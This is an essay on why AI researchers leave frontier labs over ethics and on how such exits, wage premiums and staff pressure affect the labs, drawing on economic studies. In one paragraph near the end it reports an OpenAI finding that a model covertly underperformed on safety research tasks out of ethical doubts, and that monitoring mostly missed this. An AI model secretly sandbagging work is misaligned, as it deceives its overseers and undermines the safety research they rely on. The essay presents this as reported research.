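Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned on September 8 after three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, and he accused both of gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful.

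Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before his shares would have vested. He therefore gave up money by leaving, though he kept his shares in OpenAI, which he had criticised just as harshly. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that it would have to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

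Coxon resigned over what he thought the race would lead to and Anthropic's decision to take part in it. To keep him, a lab would have had to slow down or campaign much harder for everyone to slow down. More careful testing of the next model would probably not have been enough. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that he said he was leaving the industry, not just Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported in October that he was due to testify before the city council, which was considering a package of AI safety bills.

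Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, had always been open about the risks, and would support a lawful and verifiable way for labs to slow down together, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

### Why worried people stay

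Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him, which may weaken the fifth premise more than his exit supported it. Two of them, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, lead safety teams at Anthropic and stayed there. Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and that the company had no plan that was clearly on track to prevent it. He stressed that the risk from current models was low. Marks wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more concerned.

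As Coxon had already explained, a researcher who thinks the technology very dangerous has a reason to stay if she believes that someone will build superhuman AI whatever she does, and that her own lab is the least reckless of those trying. The greater the danger, the more it matters who builds it first. Benton describes the same dilemma among his former colleagues, who fear that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

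Concern about safety is a poor predictor of resignation. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. In the next three months, Benton, Coxon and one OpenAI employee publicly resigned over safety. There may have been others, but even ten times as many resignations would be a small fraction of the number who signed.

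The reasoning is most persuasive to staff who consider their lab better than its rivals, and much less so to someone who thinks another lab is more responsible, as Leike did in 2024. A lab with a bad reputation is therefore likely to lose people to its competitors, while a lab with a good reputation is likely to keep most of its worried staff, with a few leaving the industry entirely. The cases so far fit this pattern, but there are too few to prove it.

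### David Robinson and the safety reports

The OpenAI employee was David Robinson, who explained his resignation in The Atlantic on October 3. He had worked at the company for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). These reports describe how a new model did on tests for dangerous behaviour and are one of the main ways outsiders learn about such tests.

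Robinson objected to OpenAI's method of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its guardrails. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He wanted AI labs to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He also described his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices, and blamed the rush from one launch to the next.

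OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). That same week it cancelled the launch of a model that had failed the company's own safety tests. This suggests its checks could still stop a product, though Robinson would presumably say that catching a problem just before launch is the kind of trial and error he complained about.

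Robinson's case is strong because he had a long record at OpenAI, described a practice the company could have changed, and was in a good position to see it.

### The record so far

The table lists the cases above for which there is enough evidence to discuss a reason. "Training" means work on making models more capable.

| Date | Lab | Person | Work | Went to | Over ethics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
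| December 2020 | Google | Timnit Gebru | Ethics research | Founded DAIR | Yes |
| May 2023 | Google | Geoffrey Hinton | Training | Public speaking | No dispute with Google |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance | Founded AI Futures Project | Yes |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever | Training, then safety | Founded Safe Superintelligence | Unclear |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Jan Leike | Safety | Anthropic | Yes |
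| August 2024 | OpenAI | Suchir Balaji | Training | Personal projects | Yes |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Miles Brundage | Policy | Independent policy research | Unclear |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI | Vice-president of product policy | Policy | Not stated | Unclear |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Mrinank Sharma | Safety | Poetry and writing | Yes |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Zoë Hitzig | Economics and policy | Not stated | Yes |
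| March 2026 | OpenAI | Caitlin Kalinowski | Hardware and robotics | Not stated | Yes |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Joe Benton | Safety | METR | Yes |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Jacob Coxon | Training | Left the industry | Yes |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | David Robinson | Safety reports | Not stated | Yes |

Of the ten people marked "yes", seven worked on safety, ethics or policy, two on training models and one on hardware. This isn't surprising, because people who worry about AI tend to choose safety jobs, where they see more of what goes wrong. But this split means that departures over ethics mainly affect a lab's safety performance, and that the people whose judgement drives capability have mostly stayed or left for other reasons.

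Safety and capability research overlap. Leike helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which began as safety research and later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell. A lab that loses a researcher like him may lose future products as well as protection against harm. Monitoring and safety reports have less obvious commercial uses, though a lab may need them before it can release anything.

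Of the ten, only Leike is known to have joined a direct competitor. Others founded or joined organisations that study AI from outside, or moved to unrelated work. If a competitor gains as much from hiring a researcher as the old lab loses, losing that researcher to unrelated work harms the lab's relative position half as much as losing them to the competitor. Some of the safety researchers who left OpenAI more quietly in 2024 did go to Anthropic, and ethics may have played a larger part in those moves than anyone said.

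Departures over ethics are also very few relative to the size of the labs. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, according to Obsolete. Suppose that everyone on Fortune's list left over ethics in 2024, including Schulman, who denied it, and Sutskever, whose reasons are unclear. With Kokotajlo, Brundage and Balaji, that makes 13 people, or 1.7% of that staff. But by Kokotajlo's count, nearly half the group working on AGI safety had left.

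Ordinary turnover, like that at Meta and ByteDance, accounts for many more departures than ethics does, and mostly involves no known ethical dispute. For a lab trying to keep its researchers, offers from rivals are a bigger threat than resignations over ethics.

### The people missing from the list

A list like this can only include people who spoke up or whose disputes somebody documented. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI lost Chloé Bakalar, reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, Johannes Heidecke, who led its Safety Systems team, and Josh Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment. None of them is publicly known to have left over an ethical dispute. People in these jobs also get tired, start companies and receive better offers, so three departures within weeks of each other are only suggestive.

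Some people who leave can't speak freely. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred many former employees from criticising the company. Others wait before speaking publicly. Steven Adler left OpenAI in November 2024 after working on safety there for four years, but didn't say publicly until January 2025 that the pace of AI development terrified him. A count of ethics departures made in December would have missed him, and his later statement still didn't make clear whether fear was the main reason he left.

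Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Going by that reason, these weren't departures over ethics. They would be if the researchers had been trying to expose a danger, but outsiders may never find out whether they were.

A lab can also weaken its safety work without anyone leaving. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes repeated changes at the top of Preparedness, the OpenAI team that tracks catastrophic risks. The company reassigned the team's first leader, Aleksander Mądry. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later gave up the post. Both initially stayed at OpenAI, so neither change would appear in a count of resignations.

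Publicity is also a poor guide to how much a lab loses. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) compared view counts for three resignation posts on X. Leike's had reached 6 million views and Sharma's about 1 million, while Coxon's had 169 million within five days. Yet Leike had led a team with a claim on a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. Paddo thinks Coxon's post spread so far because colleagues still at Anthropic confirmed what he said. The recent break-ins by AI agents probably helped too.

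Press accounts also get people's jobs wrong, which makes it harder to tell what kind of researcher leaves. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) calls Coxon a former safety researcher, although he worked on pretraining. Anyone who relied on that description would miss one of the two clear examples from the training side. Paddo lists Benton among Anthropic's current staff two weeks after he left.

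The true number could be several times larger if some people left over ethics without saying so. Suppose there were five such silent departures from OpenAI in 2024 for each of the three marked "yes" in the table. The total would then be 18, or about 2% of its staff at the end of 2023. That could still hurt OpenAI if the silent ones included the few people who decide what goes into the next flagship model. But these people are well known in the industry, and reporters and rivals usually try to find out why one of them left. They could miss one or two cases, but probably not many.

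## How ethical disputes affect hiring, pay and bargaining power

An ethical dispute can harm a lab even if hardly anyone resigns, so counting resignations can miss much of the damage. Applicants may turn down the lab's offers, and its own staff may ask for more money to stay or threaten to leave unless it changes a decision.

### The price of objectionable work

Economists call the extra pay that people demand for unpleasant work a compensating wage. A job on an oil rig pays more than a similar job on land partly because fewer people want it, and the same should be true of work that people think is wrong. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, write the choice as a simple condition. A worker accepts a job if

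w − c − θ·m ≥ u

A worker will accept a wage w only if it is at least u + c + θ·m, where u is what her best alternative is worth to her, c is the effort the job takes, m is how immoral the job seems, and θ (theta) is how much this particular worker minds that. The last term, θ·m, is her compensating wage.

How much an employer pays depends on how many people it needs. Suppose only ten researchers in the world can do a certain job, and a lab makes a decision that six of them don't mind. Two want an extra $200,000 a year to put up with it, and the other two want an extra $3 million.

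| Researchers the lab needs | Extra cost if everyone gets the same pay | Extra cost if the lab bargains with each person |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | $1.6 million | $0.4 million |
| 10 | $30 million | $6.4 million |

A lab that needs only six of the ten researchers pays nothing extra for its decision, however strongly the other four object. Frontier labs are probably nearer the bottom of the table because they compete for few people, but they bargain with top researchers individually, which keeps the cost down.

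### What the experiments found

Wages in Switzerland fit the theory. Schneider and colleagues asked students and a sample of the public to rate how immoral various industries were, then compared the ratings with tens of thousands of wage records. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7% to 15% more after adjusting for workers' age, experience and other characteristics. This is only a correlation. Credit companies, for example, scored badly but may pay well for reasons unrelated to guilt.

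To isolate the effect of immorality on wages, Schneider and colleagues ran an artificial labour market with 240 people in Zurich. In each of 15 rounds, people in groups of six named the wage they would accept for writing advice to a client. Some groups had to recommend a good option. Others had to recommend the one bad option and assure the client that it would save the most children, when it actually cost the client money and reduced a donation for children's malaria treatment. The work was otherwise identical. Honest advice ended up paying about 2.90 francs a round, and dishonest advice paid 2.58 francs more on average. The gap grew over time, although people who refused the dishonest job could see others collecting the money.

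Individuals varied widely around this average. Participants had earlier played a game in which they could lie for money. Those who lied applied for the dishonest job 91% of the time, and the rest applied 62% of the time. About a fifth of the more honest group refused the job in every round, even though they could have asked for up to 50 francs. An employer with a bad reputation may therefore have to pay more and end up with less scrupulous staff.

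In a second experiment, someone else would take the objectionable jobs if a participant turned them down. The work involved spreading a false claim about gun deaths and moving donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, but whoever took the job could give up a little pay to move less money. A person who cared only about results should have taken the job to limit the damage, yet participants with stronger moral concerns tended to avoid it. Many worried researchers at Anthropic make the opposite choice and stay because they expect someone less careful to replace them. The experiments may therefore overstate how much extra pay such researchers would demand.

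People will also work for less if they approve of the employer. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, posed as a company hiring on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for very small jobs. She told some workers about the company's charitable giving and asked all of them for the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute task. The 434 workers asked for an average of 15.8 cents without the message and 14.0 cents with it, an 11% difference that was only marginally significant. Without the message, workers with perfect approval ratings asked for about 7 cents more than the others, and the message removed about 6 cents of that gap. In a second experiment on Elance, a site for larger freelance jobs, a similar message lowered bids by 44%.

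Burbano found some evidence that workers took the charity as a sign that the company would treat them fairly. If that is right, a lab that behaves badly could put off even selfish applicants, because they would expect it to treat them badly too.

*Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with Brazil's biggest job platform, which asked job seekers to rate invented vacancies. The job seekers knew the vacancies were invented, but also that the platform would use their ratings to match them with real ones. They valued a mention of good environmental, social or governance practices about as much as 10% of the average wage. In a model built from the results, skilled workers valued such practices as much as a 16% pay rise, and unskilled workers only as much as a 1.4% rise. Of the three kinds of practice, only environmental ones had a clear effect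 on their own.

Their model also implies that if every firm adopts the same practices, none gains an advantage in hiring. Presumably, if all frontier labs shared a practice that researchers objected to, it would drive away only people willing to leave the industry.

### Whether this applies to very rich people

Taken at face value, these percentages imply a cost that a frontier lab could easily afford. Paying 16% more to 1,000 researchers who each earn $1 million would cost $160 million a year, about 4% of what Anthropic reportedly spent on research compute in 2025.

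A percentage of salary is probably the wrong measure for people who are already rich, though. Suppose a researcher would give up 5% of her wealth to avoid working on a certain project. A payment of $5,000 would be enough to change her mind if she has $100,000, but it would take $2.5 million if she has $50 million. The compensating wage therefore rises with wealth, and for a lab's most senior people it could be far higher than anything these experiments measured.

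The experiments also differ from lab work in ways that make them hard to generalize from. The dishonest advice in Zurich was plainly wrong, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether their employers are doing anything wrong. People who think frontier AI is unacceptable mostly don't apply to work at the labs. The best workers on a site for one-minute tasks may have little in common with the best AI researchers, so Burbano's finding about top performers is weak evidence about those researchers.

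When Meta tried to hire Anthropic employees with enormous offers in 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match them because he thought that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached. According to OODA Loop, he said employees were staying anyway. Belief in the company's mission may explain why they stayed, but they also held shares in a company whose value was rising quickly, so they may not have given up much money.

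Anthropic tries to learn candidates' motives before hiring them. Fortune (2026) repeats a report that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that he had told them honestly he wouldn't be happy. A lab that selects for idealism should be able to pay less, but its staff will also be more likely to object when it does something they think is wrong.

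### Hiring and retention at the labs

Refused job offers rarely become public, but CNBC reported in 2019 that fewer graduates of top universities were accepting Facebook's offers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. According to CNBC, the acceptance rate had fallen from about 85% to between 35% and 55%. Facebook said the figures were wrong. Schneider and colleagues also note that two tobacco companies warned investors that their image was an obstacle to recruitment.

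No comparable before-and-after figures exist for AI labs, but two firms have tried to measure how well the labs keep and attract people. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, calculated how many new employees were still at each company after two years. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data counted how many researchers and advanced engineers each lab hired for every one who left.

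| Lab | Still there after two years | Hires per leaver, 2025 | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 | Not given |

SignalFire's figures come from LinkedIn profiles, which people update irregularly. The figures cover all employees, not just researchers, and predate every dispute of 2026. Zeki tracked 20,900 people through public information but excluded managers and executives, so it missed some of the most senior researchers.

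The number of hires per leaver is easy to misread because it depends heavily on growth. For example, two labs with equally loyal staff might each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them. If one doubles in size and the other grows by 10%, the first must hire 1,100 people, or 11 for every leaver, while the second must hire 200, or 2 for every leaver.

Growth doesn't explain all of Anthropic's lead. If the labs grew at their average rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, while OpenAI lost about 21. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

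EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an investor's estimate that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months. Fast growth could explain this short tenure without high turnover. If a company grows by 152% a year and nobody leaves, half of its staff will have joined within the last nine months.

Anthropic, the lab best known for talking about safety, keeps its people better than OpenAI, which has had more public disputes over ethics. The fifth premise predicts this, but there are other explanations. SignalFire credits Anthropic's culture, the freedom it gives researchers and Claude's popularity among programmers. Anthropic's shares have also been very attractive.

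People leaving Google DeepMind don't seem to be deciding mainly on ethical grounds, since their reported reasons concern the job rather than harm. In the year to August 2026, 25% of the leavers went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Five current and former employees told Nolan that people left because of aggressive offers from rivals, frustration with Google's place in the race, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Others disliked DeepMind's turn from open-ended science to improving Gemini, its main product, and Zeki's researchers suspect that tighter rules on publishing papers made the lab less attractive.

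OpenAI's record is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that ethical disputes hurt hiring. Despite the departures of 2024 and much bad publicity, it hired nearly six researchers and engineers in 2025 for each one it lost. It may have paid more or accepted weaker candidates, which this ratio doesn't measure, but its reputation hasn't left it short of staff.

### What makes leaving expensive

Much of a researcher's pay comes as shares that vest, meaning she earns the right to keep them gradually, often over four years. If she receives $8 million in shares and quits after a year, she loses $6 million, or $18 million if the share price has tripled. So quitting in protest costs the most at the most successful labs, as Jacob Coxon found when he gave up his Anthropic shares.

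A rival lab can offer a researcher new shares to replace the unvested ones she loses by leaving, but a charity or university can't. Unvested shares therefore do little to stop researchers from moving between labs but a lot to stop them from leaving the industry, which is what people do when they object to the whole AI race.

An approaching stock market listing strengthens this effect, because shares in a private company are hard to sell and employees have a strong reason to wait until they can turn them into cash. After the listing, people who have sold their shares can afford to quit, though some may still not feel free to. Axios quotes a financial adviser who says that even engineers with a great deal of stock keep asking what would happen if their good fortune ended.

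Until 2024 OpenAI used a harsher method, asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing vested shares, which were pay they had already earned. After Vox revealed this in May 2024, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. It dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promise.

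These agreements discouraged departing employees from speaking out more than they discouraged them from leaving. That still protected OpenAI, because colleagues, applicants and reporters don't learn from a silent resignation that anything is wrong. OpenAI changed the policy within days of the story, which suggests that it took the threat to its reputation among researchers seriously.

Some labs also use non-compete clauses, which bar people from working for a rival for a set time after they leave. Fortune (2025) describes strict non-competes as one of the main ways labs try to keep top researchers. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce them against employees. Britain does if the terms are reasonable, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some people in London on full pay for up to a year before they could join a competitor. The field changes so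 fast that a year away can make a researcher's knowledge much less valuable to a new employer.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in an organisation that is getting worse can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Managers are more likely to listen to a complaint if they believe the person might otherwise leave. But if leaving is too easy, those who care most leave first, and nobody with much influence remains to complain. Loyalty can keep such people around long enough to argue.

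OpenAI's safety staff in 2024 fit the pessimistic half of this theory. They could easily leave for Anthropic, and those who stayed had fewer allies.

A company that cares only about money should give in when it expects departures to cost more than giving in would. Suppose 20 researchers object to a contract, each has a 10% chance of quitting over it, and each resignation would cost the lab $50 million. The expected loss is 20 × 0.1 × $50 million, or $100 million, so the lab should drop the contract if it would earn $30 million but keep it if it would earn $500 million. Staff can improve their odds by persuading more colleagues to join them, making their threat to quit more believable, or choosing demands that are cheap to meet.

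According to its prospectus, Anthropic will issue its employees a special class of shares that carry votes on certain limited matters but no right to profits. A separate share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary questions, although a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' votes therefore matter when employees agree with the founders, but seem to give them little power to oppose the founders.

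### Project Maven, the 2023 letter and the Pentagon dispute

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees eventually signed a letter asking Google to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract when it ran out the next year. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

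The employees who signed the letter against Project Maven were less than 5% of Google's workforce, but Google had little revenue to lose by agreeing to their demand and was competing hard for AI researchers. The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first. Google chose not to renew it, but other contractors, including Palantir, carried on with the project. In February 2025, Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after adopting it.

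OpenAI's staff had far more power in November 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The threat was believable because Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. Losing nine tenths of its staff would have made OpenAI almost worthless, and meeting the demand cost it no money. Altman returned within five days, most of the directors who had removed him left the board, and he has kept his job since.

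The 2023 staff letter demanding Sam Altman's return to OpenAI is the strongest evidence that researchers can force a lab to change course, but it isn't evidence that they will do so for ethical reasons. The board had accused Altman of not being candid. Some employees signed out of loyalty to him or because they thought the board had behaved recklessly. Many were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without him. Their pressure defeated the board, which was supposed to restrain the company and had a legal duty to OpenAI's charitable mission rather than to investors.

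The Pentagon dispute of 2026 tested whether staff at several labs could act together. In late February, while Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, hundreds of employees at Google and a smaller number at OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to refuse the same uses. The signers argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that another would give in, and that this would work only if none of the companies knew where the others stood.

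OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. The company said the agreement respected the same limits, but critics, including some of its own staff, thought the wording was too weak. Within days Altman admitted that the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski resigned anyway. At Google, more than 500 employees asked the chief executive in April to refuse classified military work, but the company reportedly signed a classified agreement within days.

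Staff won better wording at OpenAI and very little at Google. The Pentagon's existing contracts with the labs were worth at most $200 million each, and none of these companies needed the money. But the penalties for refusing had grown since Maven. The president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, that a divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and that Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The company warns investors that the dispute could make customers delay purchases or go elsewhere. A few hundred staff signatures, mostly without an explicit threat to resign, were never likely to outweigh these risks.

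These disputes give the fifth premise limited support. Researchers can win good terms from a lab when they are nearly unanimous or when the lab gives up little by agreeing. When they are divided over an ethical question and the lab would have to give up a lot, they have mostly won small changes, and even Google's large concession didn't last.

### Whether automation takes this power away

A mass walkout threatens a company because it stops work, so the threat weakens as AI agents become able to do more of that work. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. When OpenAI researchers were given a hypothetical choice, the median researcher said they would rather lose 40% of their team than their coding agents. If they are right, a strike by a third of the staff might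 slow OpenAI down less than losing the agents would.

The loss of bargaining power would be uneven. Petitions need many signatures, and most of the people who sign them do work that AI is learning to do. The few who choose research directions may gain power for as long as AI can't replace them, because each of their decisions would direct far more work. Anthropic lists harm to Amodei's reputation among its risks, so it still depends on at least one individual. But a lab can keep a handful of people happy more easily than several hundred, because it can pay each of them separately, put them in charge of something, or persuade them.

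Automation may also weaken employees' voice by leaving fewer people who see the work and can object to a problem or tell others about it. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns of losing sight of its own operations as it relies more on Claude.

However, replacing people who object doesn't guarantee that their replacements will always give full effort. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some safety research than on closely matched work, without disclosing it, and that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. It thought that openly refusing would arguably have been the right response to many of the tasks.

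The model's behaviour gives nobody bargaining power, because it came with no demand and OpenAI can try to train it away. But it does mean that objectionable work might harm a lab even when no people are involved. When a researcher refuses a task, her manager at least knows it isn't getting done, whereas OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed what the model was doing.

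## What studies of science and business show about losing key people

The sixth premise is that losing researchers makes a lab do worse. The history of frontier labs can't show whether this is true, because there are only about five of them and each has lost people for several reasons at once. Universities and ordinary companies provide thousands of cases, and economists have found ways to separate the effect of losing someone from the reasons people leave.

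### Why a decline after an exit proves little

Suppose a lab's next model is going badly. The researchers see the test scores months before the public does, and some of them take jobs elsewhere. Then the model comes out, customers are disappointed, and the lab drops in the rankings. An outsider sees departures followed by a decline, although the researchers left because the lab was already declining.

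Departures can also look less harmful than they are. Rivals tend to recruit from the labs that are doing best, as Meta did from OpenAI in 2025. A successful lab may therefore lose many people and keep improving, even if every departure slowed it down.

To get round this, economists look for losses that had nothing to do with how well the organisation was doing, such as when a scientist dies of a heart attack or a government expels people because of their religion.

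They also need a comparison group, because people's output changes over time anyway. The usual method, called difference-in-differences, calculates

effect = (change among people who lost a colleague) − (change among similar people who didn't)

If the first group goes from 10 papers a year to 9, and the second goes from 10 to 9.5, the loss reduced the first group's output by half a paper a year. Looking at the first group alone would have doubled the estimate.

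### Scientists whose star co-author died

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) searched a list of 10,349 elite American life scientists and identified 112 who had died suddenly while still doing research, at an average age of 57. They tracked 5,267 of the dead scientists' co-authors at US medical schools and matched nearly all of them with a similar scientist whose own elite co-author was still alive. They measured output by counting papers, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals.

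After a star's death, the co-authors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group and never recovered. Excluding papers written with the star, it fell by about 5%. The gap took three or four years to become statistically clear, perhaps because the survivors were still using the star's last ideas and their own existing grants. As a check, Azoulay and colleagues gave the comparison group made-up dates of bereavement and found no effect.

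The average star had 47 of these co-authors, so an 8% drop for each adds up to roughly the output of four people, on top of the loss of the star's own work. But only about 12% of the co-authors worked at the star's institution, so most of the loss fell on other universities. A company whose researchers work mainly with each other would suffer nearly all of the loss itself.

The co-authors could have lost help with their work, a useful contact or a source of ideas. Lost help can't explain much of the drop, because the average co-author hadn't published with the star for nine years. Lost contacts don't seem to explain it either, since co-authors of stars who had sat on grant committees lost no more than the others. But co-authors who worked on the topics most similar to the star's suffered an extra drop of more than 10%, and those whose star was heavily cited also seemed to lose more. Azoulay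 and colleagues conclude that the loss was probably one of ideas, though they call their case circumstantial.

If they are right, this also somewhat supports the fourth premise, because a star's colleagues value her partly for something that another competent person can't easily supply. So far, agents have also been worst at this kind of contribution.

### Newcomers after a star's death

After a star scientist died, the field as a whole did much better than the star's co-authors. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists, some sudden and some after a long illness. It used keywords and the words in titles and abstracts to identify 3,076 narrow subfields where they had worked, and compared these with 31,142 subfields whose stars were still alive.

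The star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the affected subfields. Other researchers published 8.6% more, which fully made up for the collaborators' decline within five years. The number of their papers that went on to be among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter hardly changed.

Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions, but they drew on newer research and mostly didn't build on the star's work. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders hadn't wanted to challenge such a dominant figure. Stars apparently hadn't kept them out by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on a federal grant committee and three had edited a journal. Fewer newcomers arrived when the star's old collaborators were a close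 group or held much of the subfield's funding.

Science as a whole may not have gained anything. The newcomers wrote no more papers in total than before, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere.

The effect of a departure on an AI lab depends largely on whether the lab is more like the star's collaborators or more like the field. If a dominant researcher leaves and the same team carries on with the same ideas, the lab will probably suffer a lasting loss. If her departure lets people with different ideas take over her projects, the lab might even gain. But newcomers to a lab's research programme have to be hired and given chips, whereas researchers can enter an academic subfield without anyone's permission. Some of the people with the best new ideas will also be working for a rival, where their work will help the industry recover but not the lab.

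### The scientists Germany expelled

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities. Some departments lost many of their best people, while others lost nobody. A decade later, Allied bombing destroyed the buildings of some departments but not others. Researchers can therefore compare the effects of losing people with the effects of losing facilities.

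Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, found that losing 10% of its scientists to dismissals lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run (a standard deviation measures how widely output varies). Losing 10% of its facilities to bombing lowered it by only 0.05. The departments eventually recovered from the bombing but not from the dismissals. Losing star scientists was especially damaging, according to a summary published by LSE.

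Waldinger's *Peer effects in science*, which uses records of physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938, found no sign that the scientists who remained became less productive after losing brilliant colleagues in their department. However, his thesis, *Education and mobility*, found that losing a co-author of average quality lowered a scientist's output by about 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. An earlier version of *Peer effects in science* adds that PhD students, unlike professors, depended heavily on the quality of their own department.

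So most of what a department lost was probably the dismissed scientists' own work, which it never managed to replace. A likely reason is that good scientists prefer to work near other good scientists, so a department that loses its best people has trouble hiring others as good. The same could happen to an AI lab.

But Germany's dismissals also shrank the supply of replacements. Every university in the country lost access to the same people at once, and many of them went abroad. When one lab loses ten researchers to a rival, everyone else in the industry is still available to hire. So Germany's experience is a better guide to what would happen if large numbers of researchers left the industry altogether, as Jacob Coxon did.

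### Inventors who lost a partner

Companies can move staff, raise pay and change people's duties more easily than universities can, so studies of inventors may be closer to the situation at an AI lab. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) combined US patent records with tax data and identified 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. It compared 14,150 of their former co-inventors with 13,350 people whose co-inventors matched the dead inventors in age and number of patent applications but were still alive.

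Eight years after an inventor's death, the surviving co-inventors earned about 4% less than the comparison group. Their patent count, weighted by how often later patents cited each one, was down by 15%. The inventors who died were mostly not stars, so losing an ordinary colleague can also reduce earnings and patenting.

The damage from the deaths was concentrated in close teams and mostly affected the inventions that partners would have made together. Disruption across the whole company did not explain the result. Jaravel and colleagues tested for it by looking at inventors who had the same employer as the person who died but had never patented anything with them.

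They attribute the loss to team-specific capital, meaning skills and knowledge that are useful only when particular people work together. Two partners may know which parts of a problem each handles better and which of the other's hunches to take seriously. The data fit better with partnerships becoming more valuable over time, as people learn to work together, than with pairs being well matched from the start. If good matching were the explanation, a new partnership would have been worth as much as an old one.

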